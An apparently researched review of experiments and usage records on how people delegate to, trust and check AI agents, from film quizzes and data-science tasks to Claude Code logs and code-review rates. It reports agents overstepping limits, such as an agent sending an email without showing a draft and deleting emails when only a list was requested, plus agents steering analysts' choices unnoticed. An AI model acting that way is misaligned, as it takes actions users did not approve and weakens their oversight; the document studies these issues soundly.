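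In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across all the experiments, when nobody was paid for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2 percent right. People with AI must therefore have missed some questions that they would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

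Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. That is true of the results, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone whose experience suggests that AI is right about films three times in four is behaving reasonably if he accepts its answer and reports 76 percent confidence. The experiments show that people can be badly miscalibrated on an unusual kind of question without noticing. They are weaker evidence that AI made people less able to recognize their own ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, according to IBM Think.

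Three of the experiments also tested whether money improves accuracy. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How advice appeared | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, payment rule stated once | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
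| On request, reminder at every question | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Automatically, reminder at every question | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 |

Payment raised accuracy with AI by five to seven points, but people with AI still did far worse than people without it. Where participants saw a reminder at every question, payment closed about a third of the gap. When participants had to request advice, those who stood to lose money asked for it less often (4.5 times out of six, instead of 5.3, in the experiment with reminders). They also declined more questions, but those with AI declined only 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for those without it.

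At these rates, the payment rule implies an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions for people with AI, and 3 cents for people without. Under the rule, answering earns money on average when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In the experiment that measured both, payment left the confidence of people with AI almost unchanged, at 74 out of 100, so they still had reason to expect a gain from answering. Stakes larger than ten cents might have made people check more, but checking would have been hard without another source.

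Participants in these film experiments did not learn after each question whether they had been right. Jones and colleagues tested how much such feedback matters. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend, and it defended the right one in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence the assistant still had.

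Jones and colleagues measured how often an AI assistant persuaded participants in their last conversation with it, after four earlier ones. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the researchers found no reliable difference.

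Participants also relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and feedback mainly reduced their reliance when the assistant failed rather than building trust when it succeeded. In a comparison, participants followed AI advice 83 percent of the time and human advice 65 percent, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers.

Ordinary assistants are harder to learn about than ones that are always right or always wrong. An assistant that errs on a fifth of questions has a 41 percent chance of answering four in a row correctly. After four questions, a user who started out trusting it would often have no reason to trust it less, even if they saw the correct answer each time.

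## Experiments on handing tasks over and checking the result

A few experiments study situations closer to delegation than answering questions with a chat assistant. In some, people choose whether to let an AI do a task in their place. In others, they work with an agent for half an hour or more and then have to vouch for the result. Most of these experiments are small, and only some measure both the quality of the agent's work and what people thought of it.

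### Belief and the choice to delegate

Biswas and colleagues tested how beliefs about an AI affect delegation. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering everyday questions about pictures. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right in three of the ten grammar rounds, six of the travel rounds and nine of the picture rounds. After each round participants saw the AI's answer, their own if they had given one, and the correct one.

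Participants in this experiment didn't have to check the AI's work or fix anything when it failed. The best rule was therefore to delegate whenever the AI was more likely to be right than they were, which is simpler than the delegation threshold. On the grammar task, anyone who could do as well as a coin flip had a better chance of being right without delegating.

To find that participants revised their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, the researchers worked out the prescribed amount from the participants' own answers. At the start of each task, they asked people how likely the AI was to be right, and what they would think after one correct answer or one wrong one. Suppose someone says 60 percent, and expects to move to 64 after a correct answer and to 54 after a wrong one. He is treating his opinion as if it rested on nine earlier results. Bayes' rule then sets the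 change after each new result at

(result − prescribed belief so far) / (9 + t),

where the result is 1 or 0 and t is the number of results he has seen, including this one. A wrong first answer should lower his belief by 6 points, and at the measured rate of 0.52 it would lower it by about 3. After ten grammar rounds he should think the AI is right 44 percent of the time, but he would still put it at about 52 percent. He might well go on delegating to an AI that is right three times in ten.

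The estimate of 0.52 comes from fewer than half the rounds, because many participants gave inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions. Looser exclusion rules gave estimates of 0.47 to 0.49. Careless answers make the benchmark noisy, and noise alone would pull the estimate below 1, so part of the apparent caution could be measurement error.

People were more likely to delegate when they believed the AI was more accurate. In a logistic regression, which models the odds of delegating, the coefficient on belief was between 1.6 and 1.8, with belief measured from 0 to 1. Each 10-point increase in belief multiplied the odds by about 1.2. Someone who delegated half of the time at a belief of 30 percent would delegate roughly three quarters of the time at 90 percent. Delegation thus rose clearly with belief, but much more gradually than the threshold rule implies.

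Belief in the AI doesn't fully determine whether people delegate, partly because people differ in how confident they are in their own ability. In a model that included both, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence, so about twelve extra points of self-confidence cancelled ten extra points of belief. This is roughly what we would expect from people who weigh the AI's chances against their own.

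Biswas and colleagues conclude that subjective belief drives delegation more than objective performance does. Their best evidence is that participants' expectations at the start of a new task depended on what they had come to believe about the AI during the previous one. Once the statistical model included those beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict expectations, so accuracy mattered only as far as it had shaped what participants believed.

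The design makes it harder to separate the effects of perceived and actual reliability on the choice to delegate. The AI had a single accuracy level on each task, and the main regression has a separate term for each task, so those terms would absorb any direct effect of accuracy. Participants delegated more on the travel and picture tasks, where the AI was better, than on grammar. This suggests that delegation followed reliability to some extent, though people may also have felt less able to do those tasks themselves.

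Some of the differences in belief existed before participants saw the AI answer. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task with a belief that was about 8 points higher. Those with higher AI literacy ratings also started out more optimistic.

### Finishing an analysis and checking it

The grammar task showed the correct answer on the screen after each round, but most work that agents do comes with no such answer. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, chose a task in which a wrong result looks like a good one. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes for an assessment that the company had used to hire data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They used GitHub Copilot, a coding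 tool, as an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud as they worked.

The assessment asked for a model that predicts which employees will leave the company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute label. Ma and colleagues knew from a pilot that an agent given the whole brief at once makes an error called label leakage. For example, the agent might mark everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as "leaving", then train a model to predict that mark from hours and meetings. The model would score 90 percent or more because it recovers the agent's rule, but it would have learned nothing about who leaves.

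The researchers scored each notebook, the document that holds the code and its results, for completeness and validity. A complete notebook had a recommended method with reasons, code that had run, example outputs, and a discussion of what real use would require. For validity, graders checked whether the notebook dealt openly with the missing data, built a reasonable substitute, avoided label leakage, and kept test data separate from training data. Graders gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points and left items that did not apply out of the total.

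A language model proposed the scores, and two researchers with data-science expertise checked them against the notebooks and changed 15 of 160. Most changes were to items where the model had missed label leakage, the error that the participants' agent tended to make.

The table shows how participants with different ways of working scored, as a percentage of the available points.

| Phase | What participants did | Participants | Completeness | Validity |
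|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pasted in the brief | 9 | 82 | 51 |
| Planning | Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38 | 50 |
| Planning | Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 18 | 65 |
| Implementation | Left it to the agent | 13 | 68 | 52 |
| Implementation | Steered the method themselves | 6 | 27 | 62 |
| Review | Skimmed the result | 9 | 79 | 52 |
| Review | Asked the agent questions | 6 | 46 | 53 |
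| Review | Criticized and directed | 4 | 16 | 62 |

The researchers also rated, on a five-point scale, how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Participants who kept more tended to have less complete notebooks (a correlation of −0.59) and to explain the work better afterwards (0.73).

Ma and colleagues also say that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The gaps in validity are 10 to 15 percentage points, or about one point out of eight, and only 17 notebooks had enough content to score. Validity did not differ significantly between participants who understood their work well and those who did not.

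The scoring may also have favoured people who did not finish. Someone who acknowledges the missing data, builds a sensible substitute and runs out of time gets full marks on the two items that apply. Someone who does the same but goes on to train a model with label leakage loses points on a third item, which did not apply to the slower participant.

Eight participants counted as experts, based on their answers about their data-science experience. They put exploring the data and questioning the agent ahead of finishing, and only two produced code that ran from start to finish with example outputs, compared with six of the twelve novices. In return, they understood more, averaging 51 percent on questions about the model, the substitute label and the flaws in their own analysis, while novices averaged 22 percent.

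Expertise did not help people who were very hands-off. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and all three had worked this way. One gave the work to three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

The task was built to produce label leakage, and eleven of the fifteen models that participants trained had it. The most worrying result is that none of those eleven participants, four of them experts, noticed. The share of failures that a user notices, called d in the first section, was therefore zero for this error. All eleven would have counted the agent's work as a success, or at least not as a failure of this kind.

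Several participants tried to check the agent's work but could not. Two novices read its output closely, though one admitted that she could not really pick out issues in it. Both ended with a validity score of 38 percent. Two others had the agent check its own work and got complete notebooks that still had the leakage. One of them sent only two prompts in the session, the second to ask whether the result met the requirements.

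People also miss errors like this without an agent. In a separate half-hour without AI, participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook. Most caught mistakes visible in the text itself, such as an analysis of a tool's adoption that left out everyone who had not adopted it. Nobody noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations printed beside it were practically zero. Finding that mistake required comparing the claim with the numbers.

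Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI with data science were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and rated themselves as more successful (0.45), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. With 17 notebooks, a correlation has to be almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link between trust and validity. Still, participants' ratings of their own work reflected their attitude to AI at least as much as the quality of their notebooks.

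Participants also sometimes misjudged their own supervision. Before the session, they rated how involved they usually are when they work with an agent, on the same five-point scale that the researchers used to rate them in the session. Novices rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers did, while experts' ratings roughly matched the researchers' on average. Some of the difference may be real, because participants were rating their usual work and the session's task was unfamiliar. But only four of the twenty changed their answer after the session.

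All twenty participants worked for one company. They had 30 minutes to do a single task, an assessment that job applicants had several days to complete. With more time, the careful participants might have finished and the hasty ones might have gone back to check. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

By contrast, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomized trial at Microsoft of an agent that helps security analysts sort through emails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77 percent more accurate than the control group's and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute of work.

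The larger of these numbers is partly due to the agent moving likely threats to the front of the queue. Analysts would find more of them in the first hour even if they judged each email no better than before. The reordering is a less likely explanation for the accuracy result, which is consistent with the task being easy to check. Each email is either a threat or not, and the agent explains each verdict, so an analyst can check a small claim against the evidence. By contrast, participants in Ma and colleagues' study had to find one flaw in a long analysis. Microsoft was testing its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

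### A weaker agent that its users did not notice

Users also have trouble judging an agent whose only fault is that another agent would have done better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each employee had a budget of $100, the agents negotiated with one another, and the employees had to honour the deals.

Some of the agents ran on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and some on Haiku, its smaller one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the Opus agents got clearly better prices. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 with Haiku agents and 4.05 with Opus agents. Of 28 participants who had both at different times, 17 preferred their Opus round and 11 their Haiku round. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

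The experiment measured how much the result was worth, whereas the studies above measured whether it was correct. A seller who gets $40 for a bicycle cannot know that another agent would have got $50, just as METR's developers could not see how long a task would have taken without AI. The participants were Anthropic staff and the sums were small. People might compare prices more carefully when selling a car.

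### Judgment calls with no right answer

In 2026, Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested whether an agent can change the conclusions of people who know the subject. Their participants had experience in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The participants had to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand its advice programme for members.

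Each analyst had to make four choices about method, always between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity as the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

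The analysts chose the agent's option, which was set by a coin flip, 86 percent of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched it 50 percent of the time. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72 percent of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. In the other 28 percent, the analysts would have chosen the same option anyway, and half of those choices matched the agent's by luck.

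Many analysts had already formed a view. They switched away from an option they had said they preferred 60 percent of the time when the agent argued against it, compared with 6 percent when the agent agreed with them.

When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent used an argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned that it came from AI. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that it is unclear whether they left this out knowingly. An analyst who finds an argument convincing may see no reason to say who made it, just as he might not mention a textbook.

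This trial does not show that the analysts misjudged the agent's reliability. Both options were defensible, so the agent's advice was acceptable whichever way the coin fell. An analyst who followed it made no mistake and, by the definition in the first section, was not over-relying on the agent. TecnoAndroid similarly says that following a sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual independence.

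The trial does show that deference can go unnoticed, which matters even when each choice is harmless. Suppose a ministry asks five analysts for independent estimates and all five use the same agent. If the agent tends to use harvest per hectare, the ministry may take the analysts' agreement as confirmation when it mostly reflects that tendency.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it did not. This difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (one-sided p = 0.069 in the main model). According to Mediafax, the researchers say the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on an effectiveness threshold set for the programme.

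This also weakens the evidence for a perception gap. In the closing questionnaire, 52 percent of respondents said their recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Many of them may have been right, because the agent's influence on the recommendation was modest. They could still have been wrong about its influence on the four choices that led up to the recommendation.

The 86 percent is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial also covered only one task. An agent with no instructions might present both options evenly, or have a mild preference that nobody chose.

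Working with an agent may also have helped the analysts. Three of the 50 who used one made a serious methodological error, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. But the analysts who worked alone had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the agent.

### Regret after a successful result

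People can also be unhappy with an agent whose work they consider good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer-science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent like OpenClaw. The students gave it five tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5.

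| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as coursework | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students named this as the risky part of the task. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where users accept what the agent produced but regret that it acted without their approval. A milder form appeared with the schedule, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for.

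The name is more accurate than the researchers' explanation of it. They say that the agent went beyond what users would have authorized, but the task was to write and send the email. One student acknowledged that he had told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review because he might have wanted to change something. His complaint is therefore partly about his own instruction. This differs from the unauthorized actions that Zhang and colleagues counted, such as deleting emails when the user had asked only for a list.

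The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. The study measured success only by the students' ratings, so it shows how they felt about the agent's work but not how often the agent was right.

High stakes alone did not make the students want control. The coursework check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, yet students were content to let the agent do it without asking. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check for themselves before doing anything. The researchers think people withdraw trust when an action can't be undone and other people can see it. They acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

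The students' wish to approve emails makes sense even if the agent is very good. Suppose that one draft in ten needs a change, fixing the consequences of a bad email takes an hour, and reading a draft takes a minute. Letting the agent send everything then takes six minutes per email on average, compared with one minute for reading each draft. A student who asks for a preview therefore does not necessarily underestimate the agent, though the low trust rating alone would suggest that he does.

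The documents were made up and the agent used a test account, so the tasks had no real consequences. Students might have felt more strongly if the message had gone to their actual professor. Experienced users, on the other hand, may have learned to ask for a draft.

### Attempts to correct reliance

Better information should help when mistaken beliefs lead people to rely on agents too much or too little, but it may work slowly. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' beliefs changed too slowly even though they saw the correct answer after every round. The researchers suggest that systems display a running record, such as eight of ten answers verified in this session, and tell users how few examples their impression is based on. They did not test either idea.

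With a record of an AI's past results, users would not have to rely on memory, but a short record can mislead. An AI that is right 60 percent of the time will get at least eight tasks right in about one in six sessions of ten tasks. A record also includes only the failures that someone has found. In Ma and colleagues' study, the participants whose models had label leakage would have recorded none.

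General warnings that AI makes mistakes do not seem to be enough, because they do not help a user identify which result is wrong. Pochampally and colleagues cite an experiment by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in data analyses written by AI, although the researchers had given them such a warning.

Another approach is to let the user see the agent's plan before it acts. In an experiment by He and colleagues on agents that do everyday tasks, people easily misjudged an agent whose plan looked plausible but contained subtle errors. The benefit of showing a plan therefore depends on whether the user can spot its errors.

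That is probably why previews would suit the email better than the hiring assessment. Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acts, and they all know what they want to say to their professors. A preview of the notebook would have shown the novices the same tidy analysis, with an accuracy of 90 percent, that they saw anyway.

Pochampally and colleagues warn that previews also slow the agent down, and that users may ignore long activity logs. They suggest that users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent always asks before sending an email and never asks before searching a folder. If the menu of permissions is too complicated, though, people may choose settings that are far too loose or too strict and never revisit them.

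Correcting people's beliefs about their own ability may also help, since in Biswas and colleagues' experiment self-confidence affected delegation separately from belief in the AI. Ma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people whose confidence in themselves had become more accurate relied on AI more sensibly and performed better with it. Those studies mostly cover single decisions, such as classifying an image, where people can learn fairly quickly how often they are right.

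For longer work, Ma and colleagues recommend that agents deliver results in smaller pieces and stop for the user to check them. One novice in their study gave the agent one step at a time because she found a large block of code hard to understand and harder to fix. But working slowly does not give users the knowledge they need to check the results. A designer who spent the whole half-hour asking the agent sensible questions about the analysis built almost nothing, and afterwards he could not recall the specifics of its answers.

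## What records of deployed agents show about delegation

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and failures had little consequence for the participants. Companies that sell agents hold records of millions of sessions in which people delegated their own work and bore the consequences. These records show what users did, such as how often they let the agent act without asking, how often they stepped in, and how much code the agent produced, but not what users believed. A developer may turn on auto-approve because he trusts the agent, because he is tired of clicking, or because the agent is working on a disposable copy. Most of the records also come from software development, and the most detailed come from Anthropic, which earns more when people delegate more.

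### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20 percent of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

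Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

Anthropic explains the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve every action, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the rise in auto-approval overstates the fall in supervision. But the two rates are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. More than half of experienced users' sessions still ran without full auto-approve, and the extra interruptions could have come from those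 sessions. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a failure. In 32 percent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. If that mix is the same at every level of experience, newcomers corrected the agent in under 2 percent of turns and experienced users in about 3 percent. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting, so the share of failures that users catch is unknown.

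Approving each step does not guarantee much supervision either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the company would stop asking for these approvals by default, reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In a test by an outside vendor, 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6 percent of the clearly dangerous commands among their prompts. A user who switches to auto-approve may therefore lose little supervision.

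Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as steadily growing trust, though it adds that some users may be changing the default to suit themselves. The rise may also reflect who keeps using the product. For example, a fifth of new users might always auto-approve and the rest never do so. If the first group were three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, 43 percent of the users who got that far would auto-approve, even if nobody changed their habits. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the results came out in February had averaged about five a day. The habits of such heavy users are weak evidence of how an ordinary user's trust develops.

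### Why the longest runs grew

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Users may have learned with practice to let the agent do more, or the agent may have become reliable enough to justify longer runs. Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation, because run length grew smoothly. If it depended only on the models' ability, it should have jumped at each release.

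This is a weak test because users do not all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a real effect of new models could look like a slope. Changes in who uses the product also affect turn length. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that one reason was the arrival of new users, since the number of users doubled by mid-February. The newsletter Latent Space says the trend rebounded when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which would support the reliability explanation, but that is a short stretch of data.

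Anthropic's internal records link delegation to reliability more directly. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what one would expect if people delegate more as an agent becomes more reliable.

However, Anthropic had Claude judge which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. Users also need the starting rate to interpret the doubling. A rise from 40 to 80 percent would take the agent past the accountant's threshold of 0.57, while a rise from 20 to 40 percent would not. The staff may also have learned to write better instructions, which would raise the success rate and leave them less to correct.

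Run length also depends on the product's settings. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default of step-by-step approval. The figure comes from the vendor's promotional material, and people who chose the new mode may have had longer tasks. Still, a change of setting can lengthen runs without changing anyone's opinion of the agent.

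How much people delegate also varies with how well they know the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. An accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce counted as an expert.

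A novice's prompt typically led the agent to take about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. Experts also succeeded more often. On the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, while users with a rating of intermediate or higher succeeded in 28 to 33 percent. The comparison is between sessions of similar kind and value in the same month.

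The people who handed over more per prompt therefore seem to have had better reason to. An agent's success rate depends partly on who instructs it, so a novice who judges an agent by an expert's results will probably overestimate how well it will work for them. But the link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because Claude judged both from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the agent correcting the user. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the resulting code.

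### The claim of a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from the longer runs and the internal results that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This implies that users as a group rely on agents too little.

The best argument that users delegate too little is that runs grew longer between model releases. A model that worked for 45 minutes at a stretch in January could presumably have done so in December if users had let it. But this shows only that the model could keep working. Whether users should have let it depends on how often long runs produce acceptable work and how much harm the bad ones do.

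Anthropic compares the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, with METR's 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It warns that the figures are not directly comparable, partly because METR's tests have no real consequences and no user who interrupts or answers questions. Still, it says the figures together suggest that users give models less latitude than they can handle.

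A 50 percent time horizon cannot establish that delegating saves time, because the agent fails half of the tasks at that length. Suppose that an agent's time horizon is five hours, that a five-hour task takes 90 minutes to specify and check, and that a failure takes two hours to clean up. The delegation threshold is then (90 + 120) / (300 + 120), or 0.5, so the user gains nothing on average by delegating. Delegating would save time if checking were quicker and lose time if it were slower, but the time horizon does not measure how long checking takes.

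Short turns are not a sign of under-reliance either, because a user can still delegate a whole five-hour task one piece at a time. Checking after ten minutes also lets the user correct a wrong assumption before the agent has spent an hour working from it.

Anthropic examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimates that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If most errors are easy to undo, the threshold for delegating is low, which supports the overhang claim. But irreversible actions may be rare because customers don't let their agents take them, and 0.8 percent of a million is still about 8,000 actions.

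In the same data, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. If people supervised most where the agent was most likely to fail, we would expect involvement to rise with complexity. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. On the first explanation, people check less because checking takes more effort, regardless of how reliable they think the agent is.

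Averages can also hide that some people delegate too much and others too little. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives. Whitehead thinks agents can do more than most people let them, but less than the hype suggests. She says most people either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why AI makes more work. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this mix, but also with a population in which everybody delegates slightly too little.

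### Code written and software released

Other records show the results of delegated work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows how much output grew after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

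| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weights on code x and human effort h, output is

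Y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The apps may be worse, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

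These counts of output don't measure how often the agents succeeded or how much time they saved. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so just as they were starting something large, although adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand. A release may also contain more than it used to, and the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. Still, the contrast suggests that developers could misjudge an agent if they go by the code on their screens, which corresponds to the top of the table, because their users see the results at the bottom.

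### One company's target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. Developers could use the AI tools without limit.

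Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because that increase could also reflect other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to other developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that output rose by a factor of 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 percent, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard.

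The researchers could not tell whether the later growth came from practice or from better models, because each new model arrived while use was climbing steeply across the company. They also tested an invented release date, in a month with no new model, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The same problem affects Anthropic's argument from smooth growth.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20 times, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. They stress that none of their checks measures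 the value of the added code.

### Less checking per change

The company's reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

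The share of pull requests that undo earlier work stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But fewer people were looking for failures, so the agents' work could have got worse without that share rising.

Greater trust in AI does not seem to explain the thinner review, since reviewers who trusted AI's work more should have approved it faster than other changes. AI-written pull requests got about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. They were also no less likely to get a human review. The company delegated more of the checking because it had more to check, and later made it policy to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

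Public projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

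Among the contributors that the analysis calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before any of their work showed signs of AI. So about 30 points of their 50-point gap with everyone else existed before they had agents. People who were used to working without review may have been the first to delegate heavily, in which case their low review rates are weak evidence of how agents change other people's habits.

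*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with no ownership of the code had no outside review on about 87 percent of their merged changes, compared with 61 percent for the half of owners who owned the most, even though outsiders know the code least and might be expected to get the most scrutiny.

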